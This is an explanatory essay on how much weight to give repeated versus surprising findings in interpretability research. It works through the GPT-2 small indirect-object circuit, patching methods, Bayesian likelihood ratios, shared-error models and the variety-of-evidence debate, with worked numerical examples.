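# How to weigh replicated and surprising results in interpretability research

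## Claims about a model's internals and the experiments behind them

Interpretability research is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers claim, for instance, that a certain part of a language model keeps track of names. To support such a claim, they record the numbers the network computes, or alter those numbers and watch the output.

How far a result should move a reader depends on how much more probable it is if the team's claim is true than if it is false. If one team searches a model for the parts responsible for some behaviour and gets the same parts in a hundred repeats, and another runs a single experiment and gets a result that nobody in the field expected, neither the repetition nor the surprise decides which report should move a reader more. To judge that, a reader has to know what each team did, including what it changed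 between runs, and how much it claimed from the result.

Both reports have real counterparts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) reran such a search on 100 resampled versions of a dataset, but the parts it found overlapped only partly between runs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) switched off what they thought were the key components of a small language model and were surprised to find that it still worked almost as well.

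### The model and the task

The model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards. It reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, the logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. A head "attends" to an earlier position when it gives that position a large weight in the information it moves. The numbers the model computes between input and output are its activations.

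Wang and colleagues asked how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The model was scored by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. The average over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The right name outranked the repeated one in 99.3% of sentences, but it received only 49% of the total probability on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task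 as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model.

### What a researcher does to the model

The least invasive experiment reads the model's activations without changing them. A researcher might run GPT-2 small on several thousand IOI sentences, store the activations at the last word in layer 8, and label each sentence by whether the repeated name came first or second. She then fits a simple classifier, called a probe, to most of the stored activations and tests it on the rest. If it labels those accurately, the activations contain information about the repeated name's position.

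Ablation goes further and removes a component's contribution. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the component's average output. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average, here taken over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name appears at a given position but removes the information about which name occurs twice.

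In activation patching the replacement comes from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment as two prompts and three passes through the model. Applied to IOI:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, where John gives the drink and "Mary" is right.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, say the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so that "John" is right.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, but overwrite the activation of a single head with the value saved from the other run, and see how far the logit difference moves.

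The researcher then repeats the last step for every head. The result depends on which prompt supplies the saved value, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the original activation is necessary. If the output requires both component A and component B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A works, and corrupting A does no harm because B is still intact. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss some of the components involved.

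The second prompt also determines what the experiment can detect, because patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. If both prompts call for a name as the next word, patching won't reveal the components that make the model predict a name rather than another kind of word, however important they are.

### The original IOI circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues found theirs by working backwards from the output. Their main tool was path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen target and keeps the other heads as they were. At the output, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero) stood out because patching any of them sharply reduced the logit difference.

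The team then found that these heads gave the indirect object 0.59 of their attention on average. In a separate test of copying, each head's output ranked the name it received among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called them Name Mover Heads, looked for the heads that influence them, then for the heads that influence those, and ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

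| Class of heads | Role in the account of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Previous Token | Copy information about a word to the position after it |
| Induction | Detect the repeated name by another route, with help from the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name |
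| Name Mover | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | Take over when the Name Movers are gone |

To test the circuit, the team mean-ablated every head outside it and measured the logit difference. The result was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. This closeness is called faithfulness. A tougher test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compares how the two perform. They stayed close for randomly chosen sets of heads, but when the team searched for the worst sets, the gap rose as high as 3.09, close to the full model's original 3.56. The model also needs more than the 26 heads. The team left the MLPs in place throughout, and the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were knocked out.

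Each type of head seemed to exist in several copies, so the team removed all the Name Movers together to see whether it had overlooked any. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Another round of path patching found other heads performing the same function, and the team classified the eight strongest as Backup Name Movers. The team suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to missing parts, but did not test this.

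### Three strengths of claim

Claims about a model's internals vary in strength, and evidence for a weaker claim is not automatically evidence for a stronger one. For GPT-2 small, a relatively weak claim is that we can tell from the activations in layer 8 which name occurs twice. A stronger claim is that changing the output of head 9.6 changes which name the model favours. A still stronger claim is that the 26 heads are the mechanism by which the model does the task.

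The computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation makes the differences precise by sorting questions into three levels, which *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) illustrates with headaches. How often people with a headache take aspirin is a question of association, which can be answered by observing them. Whether aspirin relieves headaches is a question of intervention, and answering it requires giving people aspirin. Whether yesterday's untreated headache would have gone away with an aspirin is a counterfactual question about one particular case. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that answering a question at one level generally requires data from that level. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) invokes this theorem to justify its own interventions.

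Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the ladder to interpretability. Probes provide evidence at the level of association. High probe accuracy supports the claim that a property can be decoded from a layer, but not that the model uses it, because the information may be a by-product that no later component uses. Ablation and patching provide evidence at the level of intervention. In one of their examples, patching head 9.6 can establish that the head contributes to IOI behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that it is the IOI mechanism or that the effect will hold on every similar prompt.

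The claim about the mechanism is stronger than either experiment supports. Part of what is missing is counterfactual evidence about whether the model would have failed on a given sentence without these heads. Joshi and colleagues find that roughly half the published claims they sampled are worded in a way that can be read as stronger than the methods behind them allow.

Unlike a patient, a neural network can be rerun on the very same sentence with one number changed. Méloux and colleagues treat the effect of one component, for one fixed pair of prompts, as something a researcher can compute exactly. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless keep ordinary patching at the level of intervention, because a counterfactual needs a stated model of what stays fixed while the one thing changes. This distinction matters for the Name Movers. Corrupting what a Name Mover sends to the output does serious damage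 when the other heads are frozen, but removing the Name Movers has little effect when the rest of the network is free to respond. Whether the model would have failed without them therefore depends on what the experimenter chooses to freeze.

An intervention may also fail to establish uniqueness. It can establish that a set of components is enough to shift the behaviour, but a different set might do the same. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a question of identifiability, which is whether the evidence fits only one answer or one stated class of equivalent answers. More patching of the same kind may not help, because two rival circuits may produce identical results.

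A claim about a mechanism also gains support when it correctly predicts something new. If the model works by detecting repetition, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence, such as one about Mary having a good day, between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, as a control, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence that repetition plays a role, but weaker evidence for the particular 26 heads in the circuit. The team concedes that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that the S-Inhibition Heads behaved on them in ways its analysis had not covered.

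### Rerunning, repeating and varying an experiment

Researchers who say they replicated a result may have done very different amounts of work. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" to mean getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" to mean getting consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data.

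Rerunning someone's code checks only that the published numbers come from the published computation, and much work fails even that check. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them. Most failures were execution errors, such as missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape. In another case, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit but the rerun gave 0.72, because the agent had scored only a subset of the examples. Bai and colleagues also warn that an agent told to replicate an established paper may fall back on conclusions it has memorised, in which case its confirmation of a finding as well known as the IOI circuit would add no evidence.

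Direct repetition means running the same kind of experiment again with the same method and assumptions, for example on new sentences from the same 15 templates with the same mean ablation. If the result recurs, the first one is very unlikely to have been a statistical accident, and *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* describes this check as the function of direct repetition. But any flaw in the method is repeated too. Hudson (2021), in *Explicating Exact versus Conceptual Replication*, describes a finding on cognitive dissonance that laboratories repeated for decades with different kinds of subjects, but that was misleading because every experiment had the same design flaw.

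Varied replication tests the same claim with a method, dataset or model that could fail for different reasons. For IOI, that might mean using templates written by someone else, a different corrupted prompt, or another network. Wang and colleagues took a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium and again found that only a few heads directly influence the output, though not all of these attended to the two names. It is not obvious whether that counts as the same circuit, since head numbers do not correspond between models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) discusses what would make two circuits "the same".

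Not everyone accepts the distinction between direct and varied replication. *The role of replication studies in ecology* treats the two as ends of a continuum. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, go further and call the usual split between "direct" and "conceptual" replication irrelevant and possibly harmful. They count a study as a replication only if any outcome would bear on the original claim, so that a failure would lower confidence in it. If people would treat a failure as a limit on the claim's scope instead, the study tests generality. By that standard, the examination of GPT-2 medium was not a replication, because finding a completely different set of heads there would hardly have made anyone doubt the circuit in GPT-2 small. It is worth asking before any experiment whether a failure would count against the original claim, but the older distinction is still useful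 because a reader weighing two positive results together needs to know which flaws they could share.

### Surprise, improbability and the odds

A surprising result is an observation that people thought improbable before they made it, while an improbable claim is one that had a low probability before the evidence came in. People often confuse the two, partly because "surprising finding" can mean either.

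In the case of the Backup Name Movers, the drop of only 5% was surprising, but the claim it supports, that other heads can take over, was not especially improbable, since the team had already seen several copies of each type of head and was looking for more. Conversely, a probe that separates true statements from false ones with good accuracy would surprise nobody today, but the claim that the model therefore believes the true ones would start from a low probability, and the probe's accuracy does little to raise it.

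To keep the two apart it helps to treat probability as a degree of belief: a number between 0 and 1 for how confident a person is in a claim, given what she knows. The National Academies describe science in similar terms, with claims earning a higher or lower likelihood of being true as further research comes in. Confidence before a piece of evidence is the prior, and confidence after it is the posterior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then reads:

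posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

An improbable claim is one where P(H) is low. A surprising result is one where P(E), its overall probability before anyone looked, was low.

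Suppose a reader gives a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that attention head 9.6 copies the right name to the output. A patching experiment on the head then shifts the model's answer. The reader estimates that this result had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.15 if it is false, since a head that only influences other heads could produce the same shift. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.15 = 6, so the odds become 6 to 4 and the reader's confidence rises to 60%.

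Suppose a colleague now reruns the same code on the same data and gets the same output. Given the first result, the rerun was almost certain to agree whether or not the head copies names. Its ratio is therefore close to 1, and the reader stays at about 60%, even after a hundred such reruns. An unexpected result gets no extra weight for being unexpected, because it enters the formula through the same two probabilities as any other result.

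The lower number, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, is the hard one to estimate because a claim about a network can be false in many ways, and each may produce the same positive result with a different frequency. The 0.15 above is invented, but in real work a researcher can try to estimate this probability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits shift under equally defensible choices of analysis, and it argues that researchers should measure the weight of interpretability evidence rather than assume it.

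## How much a repeated result adds

A direct repetition on fresh data is a better test than a rerun of the same code because it can fail. How much it adds depends on whether fresh data would correct whatever could have gone wrong the first time.

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain attention head copies names. She patches the head on a sample of IOI sentences and gets a positive result. If the claim is false, she may have drawn an odd sample, in which case a new one will probably expose the mistake. But her setup may also be flawed. Perhaps all her templates end with "to", and the head responds to that word rather than the names. Every new sample from those templates will then give the same positive result. A flaw like this is a shared error, and she can't remove it by repeating the experiment.

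### The shared-error model

Let r be the probability that the method has a flaw that makes every run positive, whether or not the claim is true. Let a be the probability that a run gives a false positive when the method has no such flaw. Assume for now that a true claim always gives a positive result.

If the claim is true, n positives in a row have a probability of 1. If it is false, they can come about in two ways. Either the flaw exists (probability r) and all n runs are positive because of it, or there is no flaw (probability 1 − r) and the researcher gets n separate false positives (probability aⁿ). The likelihood ratio is therefore:

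likelihood ratio = 1 / (r + (1 − r) × aⁿ)

As n grows, aⁿ shrinks towards zero, but r stays where it is. The ratio approaches 1/r and can never exceed it.

Suppose r is 0.2, a is 0.05, and the reader starts with 10% confidence in the claim. One positive result has a ratio of 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 4.17, which raises her confidence to 32%. A second positive from the same method raises the ratio only to 4.95 and her confidence to 35%. The ratio can't exceed 1/0.2 = 5, so further runs can't raise her confidence above 36%.

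The second run adds so little because, after the first positive, she should expect another whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is false, there is an 83% chance that the flaw caused the first positive, which makes a second positive 84% likely. If the claim is true, a second positive is certain. These probabilities are close, so a second positive hardly helps her tell whether the claim is true.

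If the second positive instead comes from a different method with the same r and a, and the two methods' flaws are independent, the ratios multiply to give 4.17 × 4.17 = 17.4, and her confidence rises to 66%. A common mistake is to multiply the ratios for repeats of one method too, which would give ten runs a ratio of over a million instead of the correct 5.

The model also shows that a low false-positive rate does not guarantee strong evidence. With a = 0.05 and no possibility of a flaw, a single positive would have a ratio of 20. A 20% chance of a flaw cuts that to about 4. Tightening the statistical threshold would then help less than reducing the chance of a flaw.

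Two methods seldom have completely independent flaws, since they might use the same templates or the same corrupted prompts. Suppose half of the 20% risk comes from a flaw that would affect both methods, and the other half from flaws specific to each. Two positive results then have a ratio of about 8.2, which brings the reader to 48%, roughly midway between the 35% for a repeat and the 66% for an independent method. The ratio can't exceed 10 however many methods she adds, as long as they all share that flaw.

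The value of r is the weak point of any such calculation. The 0.2 here is invented, and repeated positives from one method can't establish the true value, because a flawed method and a sound one would both produce them. A researcher can learn more about r by testing the method on cases where she knows there is nothing to find. Even a rough guess is useful because it limits how much direct repetition can add. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a flaw, any number of direct repetitions should multiply the odds by at most ten.

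### When every run is positive

The model has assumed that a true claim always gives a positive. Real experiments miss true effects, for instance because the sample is small. Suppose a working method detects a true effect 80% of the time. A flawed method still gives a positive every time, so r now appears in both halves of the ratio:

likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r) × 0.8ⁿ) / (r + (1 − r) × aⁿ)

With the other numbers unchanged, the reader's confidence in the claim looks like this:

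| Positives in a row | A true claim always gives a positive | A true claim gives a positive 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 2 | 35% | 28% |
| 3 | 36% | 25% |
| 5 | 36% | 20% |
| 10 | 36% | 14% |
| 20 | 36% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, the reader's confidence peaks after two runs and then falls. A working method has only an 11% chance of detecting a true effect in all ten runs, while a flawed one is certain to report an effect every time. Ten positive results in a row therefore raise the probability of a flaw from 20% to 96%. Results from a flawed method carry no information about the claim, so her confidence falls back toward the 10% she started with.

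*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in several settings, including police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, it assumes that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It then adds a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for example because the suspect stands out, in which case each witness picks him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If the odds of guilt start out even, confidence in his guilt begins to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three.

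Gunn and colleagues point to a rule of this kind in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that sat with 23 judges in most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty. In their model the rule makes sense, because so many judges are unlikely to agree unless something is wrong with the proceedings. They concede that the exact figures are doubtful, since judges who talk to one another don't reach independent verdicts.

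By the same logic, a negative result can strengthen the case for a claim. With the numbers in the table, the claim has a 25% probability after three positives out of three, but 86% after two positives and one negative, because the negative proves that the flaw is absent. This assumes that a flawed method never gives a negative. If it gives one 10% of the time, the gap narrows to 30% versus 42%.

The effect matters only when a working method would often miss a true result. A patching result averaged over thousands of sentences should come out the same way nearly every time, so it isn't suspicious when it does. Ten positives from ten small, noisy experiments are suspicious, because each experiment had a fair chance of failing even if the claim was true.

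Gunn and colleagues also consider a flawed method that can still partly tell true from false. Confidence falls as the flaw becomes apparent but eventually rises again, because enough runs of even a method this poor will give a reliable answer. The lasting ceiling on confidence applies to flaws that make the result completely independent of the truth.

### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Philosophers of science have long held the variety-of-evidence thesis, that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. *Evidence Amalgamation in the Sciences* lists the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap among the thesis's supporters, and Landes (2016), in *Mechanisms, Drug Safety and Varied Evidence*, adds Carl Hempel, Paul Horwich and John Earman. Allan Franklin and Colin Howson defended scientists' preference for varying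 their experiments in a 1984 article.

There are two main accounts of why the thesis should hold. The one in Earman's work and in Howson and Peter Urbach's textbook turns on correlation between results. If the hypothesis H guarantees both pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule reduces to:

P(H | E₁ and E₂) = P(H) / [P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁)]

A second result adds more support when the first gives us less reason to expect it, because we divide by the probability of the second result given the first. In the example with r = 0.2, a second positive is 89% likely after a first if both come from the same method, and 48% likely if they come from independent methods. The smaller denominator is why independent methods give 66% rather than 35%.

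Horwich argues that varied evidence is better because it rules out more rival hypotheses. For example, templates with a different ending can rule out that the head responds to the word "to", which new sentences from the old templates can't do. His account is often the more practical way to think about an experiment, since listing rival hypotheses is easier than estimating correlations.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, object that Horwich's account stretches the ordinary meaning of variety. A recent tick bite and a characteristic rash are better evidence of Lyme disease than vomiting and fever, but not because they are more diverse. Bovens and Hartmann define variety more literally, as evidence from several instruments rather than one, or about several consequences of the hypothesis rather than one. They found that the thesis is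 sometimes false under this definition.

### The counterexamples and the replies

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, which they developed further in a 2003 book, an instrument is either reliable, and always reports correctly whether some consequence of the hypothesis holds, or unreliable, and gives a positive with a fixed probability whatever the truth. The scientist doesn't know which kind she has. Bovens and Hartmann use the model to work out whether two positives from one instrument support the hypothesis more than one positive from each of two.

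In their worked example, the hypothesis starts at 50%. The consequence has a 90% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result 20% of the time. Two positive results from a single instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 80%, while one from each of two instruments raises it to 77%.

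Two positives from a single instrument are stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments, because a randomiser that seldom gives a positive is unlikely to give two in a row. The two positives therefore suggest that the single instrument works, and they raise the probability that it is reliable from 20% to 76%. When two instruments give one positive each, the probability that a given instrument is reliable rises only to 46%.

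For a single consequence, Bovens and Hartmann prove that a single instrument is better exactly when the probability that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a negative, exceeds one half. In the example, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The reversal can therefore occur only if the instrument is more likely than not to be unreliable, which few researchers would admit about their own methods.

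How a broken method behaves matters more. Suppose a program for ranking the 144 heads of GPT-2 small has a bug that makes it put them in random order. If it ranks head 9.6 first on two separate samples, that is excellent evidence that it doesn't have this bug. But if the bug makes it put whichever head has the largest output first, it will pick the same head every time, so agreement between runs is no evidence against the bug. Bovens and Hartmann's result covers the random bug, and the shared-error model covers the systematic one.

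Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that in Bovens and Hartmann's model, two reports from one broken instrument err independently even though they have the same cause of failure. Claveau replaces the broken instrument, which reports at random, with a systematically biased source that always errs in the same direction. With this change, two fully independent sources always provide more support than one source used twice.

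Real sources often fall between full independence and full dependence. Claveau also found that, in his model, making such sources slightly more independent sometimes reduces the support for the hypothesis. According to Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, this happens only if the sources are at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Landes, in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that these cases disappear under a more natural one.

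Claveau and Grenier found further counterexamples, which arise even when the sources are probably reliable. In some, each source tests a different consequence of the hypothesis, and making the sources more independent can reduce the support, however likely they are to be reliable. This result relies on Claveau's measure of partial independence, which Landes disputes. Other counterexamples concern what the researcher tests, and these are harder to dismiss because they don't need that measure. In one, a source is 75% likely to be reliable, and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%. Each consequence has a 33% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true but only a 1% chance if it is false. A first positive result raises the hypothesis's probability to 79%. If the researcher tests the same consequence again with the same source, a second positive is certain, so the probability stays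 at 79%. If she uses that source to test a different consequence and gets another positive, the probability drops to 67%.

The drop has the same explanation as the biased line-up. Even if the hypothesis is true, the second consequence will probably not hold, so two positives suggest that the source is biased towards positives. The probability of that bias rises from 8% at the start to 39% after the first report and 67% after the second. The researcher would have learned nothing by testing the same consequence twice. The second test was useful even though it lowered her confidence, because it showed that her source was less trustworthy than she had thought.

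Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more than repeated evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". In their model, testing one consequence of a hypothesis twice gives more support than testing two different consequences in 28% of the allowed parameter combinations when there is one source, and in 18% when there are two independent sources. There is no reason to think that real experiments are spread evenly across those combinations, so these percentages are not estimates of how often this happens in practice.

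Osimani and Landes (2021), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, make both kinds of source more realistic by letting the reliable source sometimes err at random and the biased source sometimes give a negative. They note that in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a long series of agreeing reports never arouses suspicion, because a randomiser would not produce one. In their own model, the thesis has far fewer exceptions, and it holds in most of the cases they consider realistic, those where a biased source is heavily biased.

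*Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* also gives a simple criterion for the exceptions, where repeating a method adds more than varying it. The choice depends on how the likelihood ratio of a biased source compares with that of an unbiased one, not on how probable the bias is. Suppose an unbiased method detects 80% of true effects and gives false positives 5% of the time, for a ratio of 16, while the biased version detects every true effect. Repetition then beats variation only if the biased version's false-positive rate is below 1 in 16, or about 6%. But such a method would be better than the unbiased one, and hardly anyone would call it flawed. For the flaws that worry interpretability researchers, such as a method that finds structure in everything it is applied to, the criterion favours variation.

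### When repetition is the better buy

In the shared-error model, a positive result from an equally good independent method always adds more evidence than another positive result from the old one. But the difference can be tiny, and a new method usually takes more work. It may take a month to build, while the old one takes an hour to rerun.

Suppose the method is noisy but unlikely to have a flaw, with a = 0.5 and r = 0.01, and a true claim again always gives a positive. Two positives from this method give a likelihood ratio of 3.88, compared with 3.92 for one positive from each of two independent methods of the same quality. If running the old method five more times takes the same effort as building the new one, and every run is positive, the six positives give a ratio of 39. A researcher who starts with a 10% probability that the claim is true reaches 81% by repeating the old method and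 30% by getting a positive from the new one. With the earlier numbers (a = 0.05, r = 0.2), she would reach 36% by repeating and 66% by switching.

Repetition is therefore the better choice when random error is large and shared error is small. It is worthwhile as long as (1 − r) × aⁿ is large compared with r. For the noisy method, the two are equal after about seven runs. For the method with r = 0.2, (1 − r) × aⁿ is already less than r after one run, since 0.8 × 0.05 is 0.04.

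Gunn and colleagues describe a case from cryptography in which repeating a test works very well, up to a point. The Rabin–Miller test checks whether a large number is prime. A composite number has at most a 1/4 chance of passing each round, so it has at most a 1/4ᵏ chance of passing k rounds. Engineers may run 64 rounds to bring this upper bound down to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a cosmic ray could flip a bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month without a restart.

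Their formula for the total chance of a false acceptance is the shared-error formula with a = 1/4 and the chance of a memory fault as r. Because r is so small, each of the first twenty or so rounds makes the test much safer. After that, the memory fault is the larger risk, and further rounds reduce the total chance by almost nothing. It stays more than 2⁸⁰ times the target of 2⁻¹²⁸, however many rounds are run. Error-correcting memory does help, because it reduces r directly.

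Few interpretability methods have an r anywhere near that small. Random error is often easy to reduce, since a researcher can usually generate more sentences and run the model on them. In such cases, it is most useful to change whatever might be producing the same false result every time.

### One neuron, several meanings

A study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, shows how large a shared error can be. A popular way to interpret a neuron is to find the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to neurons in the model's final layer, using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. One dataset contained questions from the website Quora, two came from Wikipedia, and one came from online novels.

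The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as one by Johnny Cash. For the same neuron in the same model, the top sentences in one of the Wikipedia datasets described historical events and began with a date, and those in the novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who had looked only at Quora might have concluded that the neuron detects song titles.

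To find out how common this was, the team showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set contained a pattern. Each set was either the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted combination of neurons), or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether the selection was random. Two people judged each set, and the figures below count only the sets in which both found a pattern.

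| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| A random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| Random selection | 29 | 4 (14%) |

The strength of this evidence depends on the claim. A pattern is nearly six times as likely among a neuron's top ten sentences as among random sentences, so the neuron's activation is clearly related to what the sentences are about. But the claim that this neuron in particular stands for a concept requires a comparison with random directions. Those yield patterns just as often, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Even if every neuron that stood for a concept showed a pattern, the ratio would be only 1/0.82, or 1.2, which would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 10% to 12%.

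Changing the dataset exposed the problem. More of the same evidence would not have helped, because new questions from Quora would probably have been about songs too, and more annotators would have agreed that they were. The team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to several causes. Each dataset covers a narrow slice of English and occupies its own region of the model's activation space, so the top sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours, so they tend to be similar whatever the direction stands for. Some annotators were also much more likely than others to see patterns.

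Some of the model's directions do have a stable meaning. In a separate analysis, the team checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs within any single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets. The 1.9% is far more than chance would produce, but fewer than a tenth of the trends in any one dataset held up in all the others. The team advises researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets before they accept it.

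A dataset can look varied without providing this protection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token and argues that its findings should escape the illusion, partly because its examples come from The Pile, a large collection made up of many smaller datasets. For each neuron and attention head it examined, the top examples came from at least two of these datasets. But two datasets offer weak protection, given that neuron 221's apparent meaning changed twice across three. The paper acknowledges that if a neuron is most active in only one kind of text, all its top examples could still come from the same part of the collection. To rule this out, a researcher has to find the top examples in each part separately and compare them.

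## How much a surprising result should change belief

Some claims in interpretability rest on one observation that nobody expected. Bayes' rule shows what such an observation is worth if we write it in a slightly different form:

P(H | E) / P(H) = P(E | H) / P(E)

The left side is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the probability of the claim. A surprising observation has a low P(E), so it can multiply the claim's probability many times, but only if the claim makes the observation probable, meaning P(E | H) is high.

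GPT-2 small does the IOI task almost as well without its Name Mover Heads. Suppose that, before learning this, a reader gave a 20% probability to the claim that other heads can take over. She thought so small a drop in performance had a 60% chance if the claim was true and a 2% chance if it was false. The overall probability of the observation, P(E), was then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.136. Observing the small drop multiplies the claim's probability by 0.6 / 0.136 ≈ 4.4, which raises it to 88%. The observation doesn't change the probability that dates activate some neuron in the last layer, because the small drop is equally likely whether or not they do.

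Sometimes none of the reader's hypotheses made the observation probable. Suppose each gives it a 1% chance, and together they hold 95% of her belief. She keeps the other 5% for "something I haven't thought of" and guesses that the observation would have a 20% chance in that case. After the observation, that 5% rises to 51%. She has learned that her list of hypotheses is probably incomplete, but not what to add to it. Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, think that interpretability is at this stage. They compare it to the position of a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain how the Sun produces energy, who would have missed nuclear physics entirely.

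An explanation that someone invents after seeing a result will usually make that result probable, since they chose it for that purpose. Wang and colleagues' suggestion that dropout made GPT-2 small robust to missing heads is an example. Other explanations would fit equally well, so each deserves only modest confidence until it predicts something new, for instance that a network trained without dropout has no backup heads.

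### When the claim itself is improbable

A reader who gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, then sees evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 20, should raise that chance to about 17%, because odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99. This is about a seventeenfold increase, but she should still think the claim is probably false. The table shows how the same evidence changes other starting probabilities.

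| Confidence before | Likelihood ratio 5 | Likelihood ratio 20 | Likelihood ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 10% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% | 99% |

If a finding is surprising because the claim was improbable, that is a reason to ask for more evidence. Raising a claim's probability from 1% to 95% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. Few single experiments come close, because even a one-in-twenty chance of a shared error limits the ratio to 20, which raises the probability to 17% at most.

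### The effect of searching

Suppose a researcher tests each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads for some effect at the 5% significance level. If no head has the effect, she will get about seven false positives on average (144 × 0.05 = 7.2), and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.9%. If she reports only the most impressive head, a reader who doesn't know about the other 143 will take the false-positive rate to be 5%. But the evidence is that the best of 144 heads passed the test, which was almost certain whether or not any head has the effect, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

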